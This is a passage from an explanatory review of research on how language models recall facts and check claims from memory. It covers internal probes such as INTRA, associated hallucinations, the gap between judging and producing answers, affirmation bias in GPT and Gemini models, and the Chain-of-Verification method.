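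But those facts come from the same memory, and some are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them using a model with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this difference probably arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, attempts with false facts were still correct less often, but the difference was smaller. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Keeping only the attempts with true facts would raise accuracy by about three points on each set of questions. A closed-book checker can't do this because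 it can't look up which facts are true.

Models may be able to learn to reason in ways that are more helpful for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. By default, the models did not reason in the way that best helps recall, probably because developers train them to reason mainly on mathematics and code. Training the models on recall with reinforcement learning improved their access to stored facts.

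### Correct answers that a model never gives

A model may store some facts that it never states, however many answers it generates. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such facts by comparing the answers models give with what a probe can read from their internal activity.

A linear probe is one of the simplest kinds of probe. The model reads a question together with a proposed answer, and the probe takes the model's vector at one layer. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong, without changing the model. A weighted sum can store few facts, so if the probe works on new questions, it is probably using information in the model's vector.

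Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 test questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. For each question, they then measured

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

*K* is close to a ROC-AUC for a single question. It was calculated for the probe and for scores that anyone can get from the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is right.

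In one question, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, and it confused the bus with BMW's B58 engine. The table shows the model's scores for six answers, two of which are correct.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 98.0% | 46.5% |
| Volvo (correct) | 1.2% | 92.6% | 8.0% |
| BMW Group | 0.1% | 98.0% | 6.5% |
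| BMW engines | about 0 | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| BMW | 76.1% | 94.1% | 2.4% |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.2% |

In eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct one has the higher probability of being generated in three, the higher probability of "True" in five, and the higher probe score in all eight. But the probe gives the two correct answers less than 50%, so a checker with a 50% cut-off would reject them.

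The probe had a higher *K* than any of the output scores for every combination of model and question type. On average, its *K* was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output score, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had never produced it.

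Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, but it is hard to use. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the missing correct answers had been among the samples, but nobody could add them without already knowing them.

The comparison may also exaggerate how much is hidden. The probe was trained on about 2,000 questions, while the output scores had no such training. The models did not reason before answering, and a different prompt might have brought out some of the facts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much hidden knowledge could be facts that a model can recall only in the right context.

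### How INTRA reads a claim

A closed-book checker can use the same idea on claims from any source. In March 2026, Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment), which combines probes at several layers. The model reads one atomic claim, with no question or evidence, and INTRA scores how likely the claim is to be true.

First, INTRA combines the vectors of all the claim's tokens into one vector at each layer. Let *h*(*l*, *i*) be the vector of token *i* at layer *l*. The combined vector is a weighted average:

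*h*(*l*) = Σ α(*l*, *i*) *h*(*l*, *i*), where α(*l*, *i*) = exp(θ·*h*(*l*, *i*)) / Σ exp(θ·*h*(*l*, *k*))

The first sum runs over the tokens *i*, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens *k* in the claim. The weights α add up to 1. The vector θ, which INTRA learns in training, determines which tokens count most. Suppose a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome has six tokens, and θ·*h* is 2 for "Rome" and 0 for the others. "Rome" then gets a weight of *e*² / (*e*² + 5), or about 60%, and the other tokens get about 8% each. Earlier probes often used only the last token or a plain average, which could miss the word that makes a claim false.

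Second, a linear probe turns each layer's combined vector into a probability that the claim is true:

*p*(*l*) = σ(*W*·*h*(*l*))

*W* contains the learned weights. The function σ converts any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%.

Third, INTRA adds up the results from the middle layers:

INTRA score = Σ β(*l*) *q*(*p*(*l*)) + *b*

The weights β(*l*) determine how much each layer counts, and *b* is a constant. The function *q* puts the layers on a common scale, because one layer might give nearly every claim a probability between 60% and 70% while another uses the whole range. After this adjustment, a high rank at one layer gets a similar value to a high rank at the other.

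Vazhentsev and colleagues train θ and *W* on one part of the training data, and β and *b* on another. For Llama 3.1 8B they use layers 11 to 22 of 32, which gave an average ROC-AUC of 77.7% over nine datasets. The average was 74.4% with layer 16 alone, 65.3% with only the earliest layers and 68.0% with only the last ones. This roughly agrees with the account of recall in which early layers build up the facts about a name and later layers turn them into output.

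### Nine sets of claims

Vazhentsev and colleagues trained INTRA only on claims made from PopQA, the dataset of questions about entities of varying popularity. They then tested it on other PopQA claims and on eight more datasets, about 52,700 claims in all. The nine datasets include simple statements made from templates, sentences that models wrote, and claims that human fact-checkers had examined.

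INTRA, a probe, had an average ROC-AUC of 73.3% across the datasets and three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini). Asking the same models whether each claim was true gave 72.0%, and asking them with search results in the prompt gave 77.5%. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 84.0% from memory. Using a larger model therefore helped more than adding a probe or search results, and GPT-4.1 is itself well behind today's best models.

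The next table gives the results for each dataset. INTRA and both kinds of asking used Llama 3.1 8B here, the model for which INTRA worked best.

| Claims | INTRA | Asking | Asking with search | GPT-4.1 from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 89.3% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 84.7% |
| Cities and their countries | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Companies | 93.0% | 89.5% | 89.0% | 92.3% |
| Facts with a false substitute (CounterFact) | 79.1% | 75.4% | 74.3% | 90.8% |
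| Common claims | 75.0% | 74.3% | 73.3% | 80.3% |
| Long answers on obscure subjects | 73.5% | 73.8% | 71.0% | 81.8% |
| Long answers on popular subjects | 66.4% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 87.0% |
| Fact-checked claims (AVeriTeC) | 66.7% | 62.9% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| Fact-checked claims in 25 languages (X-Fact) | 57.1% | 51.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |

INTRA's biggest lead over asking the model is on PopQA, the only dataset it was trained on. The test claims used different entities and question templates from the training claims, but they were the same kind of claim. Averaged over the other eight datasets and the three models, INTRA scores about 71.7% and asking scores about 72.6%. INTRA's overall advantage therefore depends on the kind of claim it was trained on.

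INTRA is faster than asking the model. On one graphics processor, it took 56 milliseconds per claim with Ministral 8B, compared with 250 for asking and 950 for asking with search.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also divided the PopQA claims into five groups by the popularity of the entity, and INTRA had the highest ROC-AUC in all five. Asking the model was most competitive for the rarest entities. Methods that use only the probability of the claim's words did badly on those entities, and the simplest of them improved as popularity rose. This suggests that INTRA doesn't just measure how common the wording is. But INTRA works best on PopQA, so it may not check claims about obscure people as well when they come from another source.

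The results by language are less encouraging. Only five of the 25 languages had enough claims for a reliable comparison. INTRA was the best method for Georgian, with a ROC-AUC of 64%. Methods that use word probabilities were best for Indonesian, Romanian, Tamil and Portuguese, at 59% to 71%. When asked directly, the models refused to give a verdict, or gave a similar response, on up to 58% of non-English claims. A probe always returns a score for a claim, but a ROC-AUC of 57% on X-Fact is not much better than guessing.

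### False claims that look like stored facts

A probe can read only what the model represents. If the model has strongly linked a person with the wrong city, its internal activity may look much the same as when it recalls a true fact.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use Barack Obama as an example. Text about Obama often mentions Chicago, and this association can help a model correctly complete a sentence about where he worked. The same association can lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. In contrast, a model that has stored nothing about Brenda Johnston might give Portland as her birthplace without drawing on any association with her name.

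Cheang and colleagues tested this on 12,293 prompts with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from carrying information from the person's name to the rest of the prompt, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the probabilities changed more than they did on average for correct answers, the wrong answer depended strongly on the name, and the researchers called it an associated hallucination. They called the other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations.

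Existing detection methods separated Llama's unassociated errors from correct answers well, with a ROC-AUC of 86% to 93%. For associated errors the range was 48% to 69%, so some methods did no better than guessing. Similarly, refusal training taught a model to refuse 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Their method partly creates this contrast, because they sorted the errors by an internal measure and then tested detectors that also use internal signals. But associated and unassociated errors also differed in other ways, such as the length of the vectors at the names, which was about the same for associated errors as for correct answers and shorter for unassociated errors.

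Associated errors made up about 16% of Llama's wrong answers overall, but about 29% for the most popular people and things and about 1% for the least popular. This is a problem for a checker because people probably ask about well-known entities more often, and a probe is most likely to miss confusions about them. For obscure names, a probe may do well just by detecting that the model has little to recall, much like the familiarity features in Gemma 2.

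The Volvo example shows that this is not always true. Gemma strongly associated "B58" with BMW, yet the probe in *Inside-Out* ranked both correct answers above every BMW answer. The model had apparently stored the right fact as well as the association with BMW. A probe cannot find the right fact when the model has stored only the wrong one.

### Claims unlike those in training

Probes often do much worse on claims that differ from their training examples. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a simple method that compares the average vector of true claims with that of false ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, its ROC-AUC was 99.9% on the statements about cities, 56.3% on long answers about obscure subjects and 51.6% on the multilingual claims. INTRA's results varied less, but with Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini its ROC-AUC was only about 56% on the fact-checked claims from AVeriTeC.

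Such a drop could mean that the probe learned the wrong pattern, that the model lacks the facts, or that it represents truth differently in different kinds of text. The multilingual results probably involve missing facts, since GPT-4.1 also had its lowest score there and search helped the small models a lot.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) provides evidence that the model's own representations are part of the problem. The researchers trained more than 2,000 probes to separate true statements from false ones, using three probing techniques, four model families and four datasets. They altered the statements superficially to make them look less like typical training text. The less the statements resembled training text, the less well the probes separated them, with every technique, model and dataset. The effect was smaller for some subjects, including marketing and sociology.

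## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it

A probe and a model asked whether a statement is true both work on a claim that already contains an answer. Judging that answer looks easier than producing it, just as people can often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges a proposed answer and how well it produces the answer itself. If the gap is large for facts, a model checking from memory might catch many of its own errors.

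*Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) reported an early sign of such a gap. Four models wrote short paragraphs about Wikipedia subjects. Only 10% of FLAN-T5 11B's sentences were factual, the lowest share of the four, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5. But when given Wikipedia passages as evidence, FLAN-T5 11B correctly judged 94% of the claims in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, slightly more than GPT-3.5 did.

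Much of that success came from reading the passages. Without them, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell to 74% on FEVER, and from 82% to 60% on a set of claims from an adversarial game. About half the claims in each set were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Still, FLAN-T5 did as well from memory on FEVER as GPT-3.5, which wrote far more factual sentences.

### Why recognising a fact can take less memory

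Kalai and colleagues don't give Adam Kalai's birthday, but they say it is in autumn. A model that had learned only this could reject all three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave, since none is in autumn, even though it couldn't name the right one.

We can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking one date out of 365 takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, work out how much memory a checker needs if it accepts every true claim and a share ε of the false ones. When true claims are rare among the plausible ones, the minimum is

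memory per fact = log₂(1/ε) bits

A checker that accepts only a quarter of the wrong dates needs 2 bits of memory, roughly the information in "in autumn". Accepting only 10% takes 3.3 bits, and accepting only 1% takes 6.6. Accepting only one wrong date in 365 takes 8.5 bits, the same as recall. So recognition saves memory only if the checker can accept some false claims.

Guo and Li also consider a checker that gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1 and is trained to make those confidences accurate. They prove that, when memory is limited, the best such checker gives the same high confidence to every true claim and a minority of false ones, and zero to all other false claims. With 3 bits of memory per fact, one false claim in eight gets the high confidence. No cut-off can reject these claims without also rejecting all the true ones.

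The researchers trained small transformers to tell 15,145 random strings of letters from all other strings. The models' confidences were more spread out than the theory predicts, but some false strings got the same high confidence as true ones. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs) or invented ID numbers, the model needed 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made.

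Kalai and colleagues explain invented birthdays by considering facts that the model has never seen, whereas Guo and Li assume that it has seen every true fact but lacks the space to store them all precisely. But Guo and Li's theorem treats all false claims as interchangeable, so it can't predict which ones a checker will accept.

### London is harder to reject than Banana

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that a model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" much more easily than "The capital of France is London". Rejecting the first requires only the knowledge that a capital is a city, while rejecting the second requires something more specific, such as the knowledge that the capital is Paris or that London is the capital of another country.

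The size of the gap therefore depends on who chooses the false answers and how. A checker that reliably rejects randomly chosen false answers may often accept closely related ones, such as a scientist's colleague or another book by the same author, which are the mistakes models tend to make.

Davidson and colleagues score the two abilities separately. The generation score, *U*(G), is the average probability that the model gives the right answer when asked. The verification score is

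*U*(V) = (1 − α) × P(accepts a true answer) + α × P(rejects a false answer)

where α is the share of proposed answers that are false. When α is 50%, this is the balanced accuracy. They also calculate how much the checker improves on giving every claim the same verdict:

*U*′(V) = *U*(V) − max(α, 1 − α)

Suppose a checker accepts 80% of true answers and rejects 88% of false ones. The table shows how useful it is for three mixes of true and false answers.

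| Share of claims that are false | Verification score | Best constant verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.8% | 90% | −9.2 points |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50% | +34.0 points |
| 90% | 87.2% | 90% | −2.8 points |

If nine claims in ten are true, accepting every claim gives more correct verdicts than this checker does. The checker still has some value, because accepting every claim catches no errors, and the score gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms.

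### Learning, forgetting and updating a fact

To control what models had seen, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact, then fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on those sentences. The training data contained no questions or true/false checks.

Every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate them. At one stage a model could judge claims well above chance while almost never producing the right answer. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which developers normally watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

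This could be partly because a check resembles the training sentences. "Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" contains both names, so the model may only need to recognize that they belong together. The false claims may also have been easy to reject. Those the researchers describe pair an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model that knows about malaria drugs could reject this without having learned anything about Hoibalbali. Pairing an invented disease with the wrong invented drug would have been a harder test.

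The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to generate the invented facts, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off well above zero. It levelled off higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts. Kaplan and colleagues measured how fine-tuning makes models forget where cities are, but they counted only the answers that models produced. Their models may still have been able to verify some of the facts they seemed to lose.

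In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in every training sentence for a fact and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked the question and almost never gave the old one, but they accepted both when asked to check them. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. They explain that the new sentences include no statement that the old answer is false, so training doesn't teach the model to reject it. Real updates are often similar. For example, a report that a company has a new chief executive may not mention the previous one.

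Accepting both answers could be reasonable in some of these cases. A disease can have two cures, so a model that has read about both drugs doesn't contradict itself by accepting both. The result is more worrying when only one answer can be correct, as with a country's capital.

### Prices, scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside the companies that build the largest models can control what those models train on, so Davidson and colleagues compared subjects with different amounts of web coverage. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, which have since been superseded, about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, final scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. To create false claims, they changed the index values by up to 2%, changed the basketball scores by 1 to 10 points and replaced two of the five main lottery numbers.

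For recent events with heavy coverage, the models were good at both generating and verifying answers. For older or less covered events, they could often verify an answer that they couldn't generate, and for the most obscure ones they could do neither. They never fully reached the stage of doing both well for lottery numbers. This pattern matches the order in which the small models learned the invented facts, although the amount of coverage is only a guess at what the training data contained.

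Partial knowledge may explain part of the gap. A model that remembers only who won a basketball game can reject any false score that reverses the result, but it can't give the true score. Similarly, a model that knows only the S&P 500's approximate level can reject a figure far from it without being able to give the exact one.

The table gives averages over the three subjects. The first three columns of figures are for low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model writes before answering. Affirmation bias here means the rate of accepting true answers minus the rate of rejecting false ones, calculated from unrounded rates.

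| | Gives right answer | Accepts true answer | Rejects false answer | Affirmation bias, low effort | Affirmation bias, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 18 points | 29 points |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 18 points | 49 points |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 20 points | 52 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | −1 point | 2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 14 points | 13 points |
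| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 22 points | 0 points |

Davidson and colleagues report that the gap widens as models get smaller. They calculate it as the balanced accuracy of the checks minus the generation score. But guessing gets about half of the checks right and hardly any of the open questions, so even a model that only guesses has a large gap. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap, 39 points, although only 39% of its verdicts are right, which is worse than random guessing.

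The smaller models seem to know mostly a subset of what the larger ones know. GPT 5.4 missed about 7% of the answers that GPT 5.4 mini got right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed about 6% of those that Gemini 3 Flash got right. As the Gemini models got smaller, their ability to reject false answers fell more than their ability to accept true ones. In the GPT models, both fell by about the same amount.

### Two users and one basketball game

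Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 NBA game, and Alice is right. For games from around that time, GPT 5.4 gives the correct score 50% of the time, accepts the true score 80% of the time and rejects a false one 88% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 7 percentage points.

Suppose the model checks both scores in separate conversations, and that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on the other more or less likely. There are four possible outcomes:

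| Alice's score | Bob's score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepted | Accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

In the checks, the model agrees with only one side in about 73% of disputes, and in 97% of those cases it agrees with Alice. In the other 27% of disputes, it agrees with both sides or with neither.

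The verdicts may not be independent, because the model could misjudge both scores if it knows little about the game. Alice's chance of winning could then be anywhere from 68% to 80%, and Bob's from 0% to 12%, but Alice's chance is always 68 percentage points higher than Bob's. This gap is the rate of accepting true answers minus the rate of accepting false ones (0.80 − 0.12), which also determines how much an imperfect checker shrinks the difference between two systems.

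Davidson and colleagues say that asking for the score directly gives "a coin flip". The model's answer does have about a 50% chance of being right, but Bob's chance of winning is much lower, because a wrong answer will usually match neither user's score. An open question would therefore leave the dispute unsettled almost half of the time, more often than checking would.

### A tendency to accept

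On these basketball games, GPT 5.4 was slightly better at rejecting false scores than at accepting true ones. But on average over the three subjects, it had an affirmation bias of 18 points. With equal numbers of true and false claims, this means it accepted 59% of them. The pattern that Dhuliawala and colleagues showed in a few exchanges with ChatGPT in 2023 thus also appears in some much newer models, though Gemini 3.1 Pro had practically no bias.

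A model may be biased toward accepting claims because it agrees with whatever a user proposes, or because, when unsure, it assumes that a claim is probably true. That assumption is sensible if most claims people ask about are true, but it makes the model less useful to someone looking for errors.

More reasoning made the GPT models more likely to accept an answer. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of true answers, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%. The larger Gemini models changed little. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost its bias because it accepted fewer true answers and rejected slightly more false ones, but its balanced accuracy fell by 4 points.

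Extra reasoning effort changed the share of right answers to open questions by no more than one percentage point in any model. Calderon and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall stored facts, but they compared answers with and without reasoning. Here, the low-effort setting may already have provided most of that benefit. A lottery draw also has few related facts that could act as cues.

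GPT 5.4 nano declined to answer most of the open questions about the less covered subjects, which was sensible, since it got none of them right. But no model ever declined to judge a claim. The checks asked for a true-or-false answer, which may have discouraged models from abstaining. Even so, a user who sees a model admit that it doesn't know a lottery number might wrongly assume that it would also admit not knowing when asked to confirm one.

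Gemini 3.1 Pro also declined to give many of the older lottery numbers. In two replies where it was asked to check numbers instead, its verdict did not depend on knowing them. In one, about a set from August 2002, it reasoned that it had no database to consult but that statements in prompts like this are often accurate, and it accepted the claim. In the other, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably a made-up test, and it rejected the claim.

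### The song that was number one last week

Davidson and colleagues tested models on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, where only one song can hold each position in a given week. They asked the models whether a particular song held a particular position in a particular week. The false claims named either a random song from the top ten or the song that had held the same position one, three or five weeks earlier or later.

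Both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected songs from neighbouring weeks less often than random songs. The difference was greatest for songs one week away and had faded by five weeks. In a logistic regression that allows for the year and the number of weeks, using a song with the same position multiplied the odds of a correct rejection by an estimated 0.58 for GPT 5.4 and 0.63 for Gemini 3 Flash. For example, if a model rejects 80% of random songs, a factor of 0.58 lowers the rate to 70%.

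Davidson and colleagues see this as a remnant of the state in which a model accepts both an old and a new answer. For GPT 5.4, the effect was stronger for earlier weeks than for later ones, which fits that explanation. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was about equally strong for both. A song that reached the position a week later can't be an outdated answer, so Gemini may be confusing one week with the next. Two dates a week apart probably have similar representations, and key overlap could cause this confusion just as it does with similar cities. In either case, a false answer is especially hard to reject when it correctly answers a nearly identical question.

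### A theorem that links producing to judging

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that can't tell valid answers from invalid ones must make errors when it generates answers. They imagine a test in which half of the answers are valid ones from the training text and half are wrong answers chosen at random. The model isn't asked for a verdict. A rule classifies each answer as valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. The theorem is

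generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − *V*/*E* − δ

*V* is the largest number of valid answers to any question. The miscalibration term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the cut-off and the total the training text gives them. Because half the test answers are valid and half are wrong, twice the classification error equals the share of wrong answers the rule accepts plus the share of valid answers it rejects. The proof treats these shares separately.

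The rule accepts a wrong answer only if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, so each wrong answer accepted adds more than 1/*E* to the generation error on its question. It adds at most 1/*E* to the share of wrong answers accepted, because the test picks at random from at least *E* wrong answers. The model's generation error from answers above the cut-off is therefore at least as large as the share of wrong answers the rule accepts.

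Let *r* be the share of valid answers that the rule rejects. These answers are below the cut-off and have a total probability of *r* in the training text, so the model must give answers below the cut-off a total probability of at least *r* − δ. Each question has at most *V* valid answers, and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so valid answers contribute at most *V*/*E* to this total. The rest, at least *r* − *V*/*E* − δ, comes from wrong answers. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

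For example, a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and the rule rejects every date. It misclassifies only the valid answers, which make up half the examples, so its classification error is 50%. With no miscalibration, the theorem gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

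The theorem also limits how badly a model can classify. If a well-calibrated model gives a wrong date 10% of the time, the rule's classification error can't be much above 5%. In this sense, judging is no harder than generating. But the theorem doesn't show that judging is easier, and the model in the birthday example fails completely at both.

It is also weak evidence of whether a model can catch its own errors, because the test picks wrong answers at random and most of them are ones the model would never give. In the earlier example, the model has learned only that 20% of Italian physicists come from Rome. With hundreds of possible towns, the cut-off is below 1%, so the rule accepts Rome for every obscure Italian physicist. It therefore misses every case in which the model wrongly answers Rome, even though it correctly rejects most of the random wrong towns in the test.

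A model's verdict on an answer can also differ from its probability of generating that answer. In the Volvo example, Gemma 2 9B almost never generated "Volvo Buses", but when asked, it judged that answer almost certainly right. The theorem covers only generation probabilities, so a model's verdicts could be better or worse than the rule.

Finally, the bound is most informative for base models. If a base model gave the answers above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce its training loss, so training tends to keep δ small. Later training can make δ much larger. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. If δ is large enough, the theorem gives no lower bound.

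### When the false answers are the model's own

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found almost no generation-verification gap on trivia questions. They measured the gap differently, by having a model give many answers to each question, score them itself and discard those with low scores. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus that of the full set, so a gap of zero means the model's checks didn't help.

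The researchers sampled 128 answers to each of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a standard trivia dataset. Each answer's score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" when asked about that answer. The table shows the results for three Qwen-2 base models.

| | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 13.87% | 29.09% | 41.45% |
| Change when keeping the top-scoring answers | +0.04 points | +0.79 points | +0.28 points |
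| Change with a fixed cut-off | +0.02 points | −0.05 points | −0.05 points |

Song and colleagues suggest that whether a model can answer a trivia question depends only on whether it has learned the fact, so a check adds little information. On small Sudoku puzzles, by contrast, filtering raised the 72B model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. A model can check a finished Sudoku by applying the rules, but it can't tell from a name alone whether that name is the right answer. The smaller models gained nothing on Sudoku either, so even an easy check requires some skill.

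Davidson and colleagues reply that the gap between judging and producing answers exists only for facts that a model has seen a moderate number of times. They suggest that the models had seen the facts in Natural Questions so often that the gap had closed. But even the largest model got most of the answers wrong. Unless the scoring marked many correct answers as wrong, the model had not fully learned the facts, and their suggestion can't be the whole explanation.

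A more likely reason is that Davidson and colleagues made their false answers by altering true ones, while Song and colleagues used the models' own mistakes. If a model has linked an author to the wrong book, that link will probably lead it to give the wrong title and then to judge that title correct. A model's own errors are nearly always plausible, like London in the earlier example, rather than absurd, like Banana.

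The basketball figures show how much this matters. If GPT 5.4 checked its own scores, half of which are right, and still accepted 80% of the right ones and 12% of the wrong ones, 87% of the accepted scores would be right. If it instead accepted 70% of the wrong ones, that share would fall to 53%, barely above the 50% it would get without checking.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that models accept their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. When one model checked another, it accepted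 more wrong solutions if the two models tended to write similar solutions.

Lu and colleagues also found smaller gains on knowledge questions than on mathematics and logic puzzles, whichever model did the checking. The knowledge questions were multiple choice, so the study doesn't directly test names recalled from memory. Their explanation, which is close to Song and colleagues', is that judging an answer about a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

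Other differences between the studies could also matter. Filtering can't help if all 128 answers to a question are the same. Song and colleagues used base models and took one score per answer, without reasoning on the trivia questions, while Davidson and colleagues used chat-trained models that reasoned first. A direct comparison would have one model check both altered answers and its own mistakes on the same questions. Davidson and colleagues define a score for a model's checks of its own answers, but they did not test whether those checks help the model choose better answers.

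## Asking a model to check its own draft

Song and colleagues had models score their own trivia answers one at a time, but the scores hardly helped. In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced a more involved method, Chain-of-Verification, in which the model questions its own draft.

### Four steps and four versions

The same model carries out all four steps from memory:

1. It answers the user's question as usual. This is the draft.
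2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It reads the draft along with the questions and answers, and writes a final response.

If the draft gives the dates of the Mexican-American War as 1846 to 1848, a checking question could be "When did the Mexican-American War start and end?" The question leaves out the dates, so the model has to recall them again.

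Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four versions of the method, which differ mainly in what the model can see while it answers the checking questions:

- In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt that also contains the draft.
- In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a second prompt, which doesn't contain the draft.
- In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt, so the answers can't influence each other either.
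- The factor-and-revise version adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares its answer with the draft and labels the two consistent, inconsistent or partly consistent.

The comparison can go wrong even if every fact is right. In one of their examples, a draft mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845, and the model answers a checking question that Texas seceded from Mexico in 1836. They write that the comparison should reveal an inconsistency. But both dates are correct, because Texas was independent in between. A model that followed this example could delete a true statement.

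### What Llama 65B gained and lost

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama 65B. They used 56 list questions, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", and 55 harder ones based on Wikipedia categories like Mexican animated horror films. The model also wrote short biographies, and a separate model with retrieval estimated what share of their facts were supported.

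| | Correct names, easier lists | Correct names, harder lists | Supported facts, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. The two-step and factored versions performed too similarly to rank with so few list questions. On the biographies, the explicit comparison helped more than hiding the draft did.

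Much of the improvement came from deleting names and facts. On the 56 easier list questions, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of roughly a third. The biographies lost less correct information. They shrank from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3, losing about four unsupported facts and half a supported one. On 418 closed-book questions that each had several answers, the factored version found 46% of the correct answers, up from 38% in the draft.

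The method works on lists because Llama correctly answered about 70% of the individual questions about the listed names. Even a wrong answer to a checking question can remove a name that doesn't belong on the list, as long as the model gives a city other than the one the list is about. But a wrong answer can also remove a correct name.

Yes/no questions worked less well than open ones. On the harder lists, the factored version reached 22% with open questions, 19% with yes/no questions the model wrote, and 16% with yes/no questions from a fixed template about whether each name answered the original question. These differences are small for a set of 55 questions, but they are consistent with affirmation bias.

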